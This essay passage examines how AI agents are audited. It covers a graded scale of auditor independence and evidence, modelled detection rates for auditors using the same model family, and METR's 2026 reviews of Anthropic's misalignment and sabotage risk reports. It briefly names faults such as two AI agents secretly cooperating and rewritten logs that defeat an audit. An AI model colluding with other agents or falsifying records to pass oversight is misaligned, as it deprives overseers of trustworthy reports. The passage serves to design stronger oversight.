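Occasional tests may be enough. Suppose an auditor has approved weak scanners for 10 of its 40 clients. A regulator that retests four of the clients, chosen at random, has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the ten. The main drawbacks are that the regulator needs expert staff and that one more organisation has access to customers' personal data. Customers must then trust the regulator's judgement, but ACME can't choose or dismiss the regulator.

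### Grading the auditor's independence

Most rules treat auditors as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead combine their scale for evidence with two similar scales:

| Score | Who controls the auditor | What technology auditor and auditee share | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators of the audited system | The same AI model, tools and hosting | Nothing, since it is the AI agent's own account |
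| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Changes by the agent, but not by its provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud provider | Changes after the record's hash is public |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data separately | Fabrication before the hash is public |

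The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest point. A regulator's auditor that relies on the agent's own account gets a grade of 0, whatever the auditor's legal powers. If a company won't disclose which technology it uses, the audit can score at most 1 in the middle column.

In the paper's example of an audit using enclaves, an outside firm checks an AI agent that handles purchasing. The firm scores 2 for control because the auditee pays it. It uses another vendor's model and a program with fixed rules, and both the agent and the auditor's model run with attestation. The audit scores 2, 3 and 3, for a grade of 2. Only a change in who appoints and pays the auditor could raise the grade.

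ACME's audit would score lower if only the scanner ran in an enclave. If ACME pays the auditor, who uses a different model and different tools, control and technology each score 2. The signed leak count alone would score 3 for evidence, but the evidence score depends on the weakest record that the conclusion needs. ACME's administrators can rewrite the logs, so the logs and the whole audit score 1. Signing the records and giving a Merkle root to an outside witness would raise both the logs and the audit to 2.

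#### The figure of 5.9%

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would find. In their best-known example, a company's internal audit team uses a second AI agent from the same model family as the one under audit and reads the provider's logs. The team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see.

The 5.9% figure is the output of a model whose parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and nobody has measured it. They assume that an agent misses 10% of faults, and that in 90% of those cases a second agent from the same family misses the fault for the same reason. Out of 100 faults that the first agent missed, the second can therefore find at most 10, and it finds 9.9 on average. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, so it would report 5.9 of the 100. With other plausible values for the two assumptions, the result ranges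 from 2.0% to 15.7%.

The calculation covers four kinds of fault, including an employee who rewrites the log and two agents that secretly cooperate. The worst result among the four matters most, because a cheat can choose the method:

| Audit | Scores | Grade | Faults found and reported in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
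| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

According to these figures, an internal team with different technology does almost six times as well as an outside firm using the auditee's model family. That ranking would reverse if the internal team reported less than about 10% of what it found. A rate that low is hard to believe for ordinary bugs, but managers might well suppress reports of faults that would make the company lose its certificate, so the model is more reliable for accidents than for fraud.

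The results at the top also depend heavily on an assumption about how rarely different AI models fail together. With a more cautious value, the outside firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8%. None of the four faults involves records falsified before anyone has hashed them, such as ACME's deletion of 81 leaks at the end of the week. If Ghanem and Al-Bander include that fault, every audit with an evidence score below 3 drops to zero in the worst case.

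Audits with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6%, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three scores. But even three perfect scores can't show that the auditor asked the right question. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance", which fairly describes ACME's 0.495%.

#### How this differs from assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade how much the auditor verifies for itself. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information than in current practice, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

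The two scales can give very different results for the same audit. An auditor might interview ACME's staff, read all its source code and examine every log, which is far more access than most auditors get. But if ACME could have rewritten those logs, the evidence would score only 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. A certificate should therefore include both results.

It should also state who did the grading. Certisyn, the verification provider, gave its own published records a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence. Its author acknowledged that a company grading itself is a form of self-review, which would score 0 for control.

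### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Readers of a certificate usually can't see how much the auditor's conclusion depends on confidential evidence. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic make this dependence unusually visible. They assess safety claims and don't lead to a certificate, but they put the public in the same position as ACME's customers.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher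 risk.

Anthropic gave METR an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not judge whether METR had interpreted the examples correctly.

METR itself depended on Anthropic's account, because it based its review solely on the internal report. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept the review's conclusions. Readers know this because METR disclosed it. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers might never have learned that it existed.

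#### More access, less to publish

METR saw much more for its next project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but in the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

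This time METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a good reason not to publish them, but a second reviewer could still read the full report under the same confidentiality terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

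METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its argument about the same kind of risk, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR was more favourable in March, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. For that review, METR read five passages missing from the public version.

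METR probably wouldn't have published this criticism if it only wanted to please Anthropic, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

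The criticism about authority is more serious. METR doesn't accept payment for its work and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its finances are therefore better protected than those of an auditor paid by ACME. But METR has no enforceable right to see anything, and Ghanem and Al-Bander require such a right for a score of 3. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions can decline to invite it again.

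### Whether liability and reputation are enough

Investors rarely see a company's ledgers, yet they rely on its audited accounts. An audit firm that approves false accounts can face lawsuits and lose its other clients, so it has strong reasons to be careful. The same pressures could keep AI auditors honest without public logs, second auditors or tests by a regulator. Relying on these pressures would be cheaper, and it would let auditors make judgements about scope and metrics that can't be reduced to a fixed procedure.

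Financial audit, however, has needed more than these pressures. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's most respected audit firms when its client Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Its reputation hadn't prevented the failure. The US Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. The board is the model for Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors". BF Borgers produced its copied papers even under that system.

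Financial auditors can also get evidence from outside the company, such as a bank's confirmation of an account balance. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in banks turned out not to exist. EY had approved its accounts for years. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new public-interest clients for two years. ACME's auditor has no similar outside source for the leak rate. The email gateway can be used only to confirm that the log is complete.

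People also tend to discover missing money when a company can't pay its bills, but they may never discover a leaked phone number. The customer may not know that a stranger received it, and would struggle to prove a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit. Even if a customer sued the auditor a year later, ACME would have deleted the logs, so nobody could run a better scanner on them.

Liability would therefore be more effective if auditors had to keep their test examples, review notes and approved code for as long as someone can sue them. A court could then see that all 200 of the auditor's sample replies used domestic formats.
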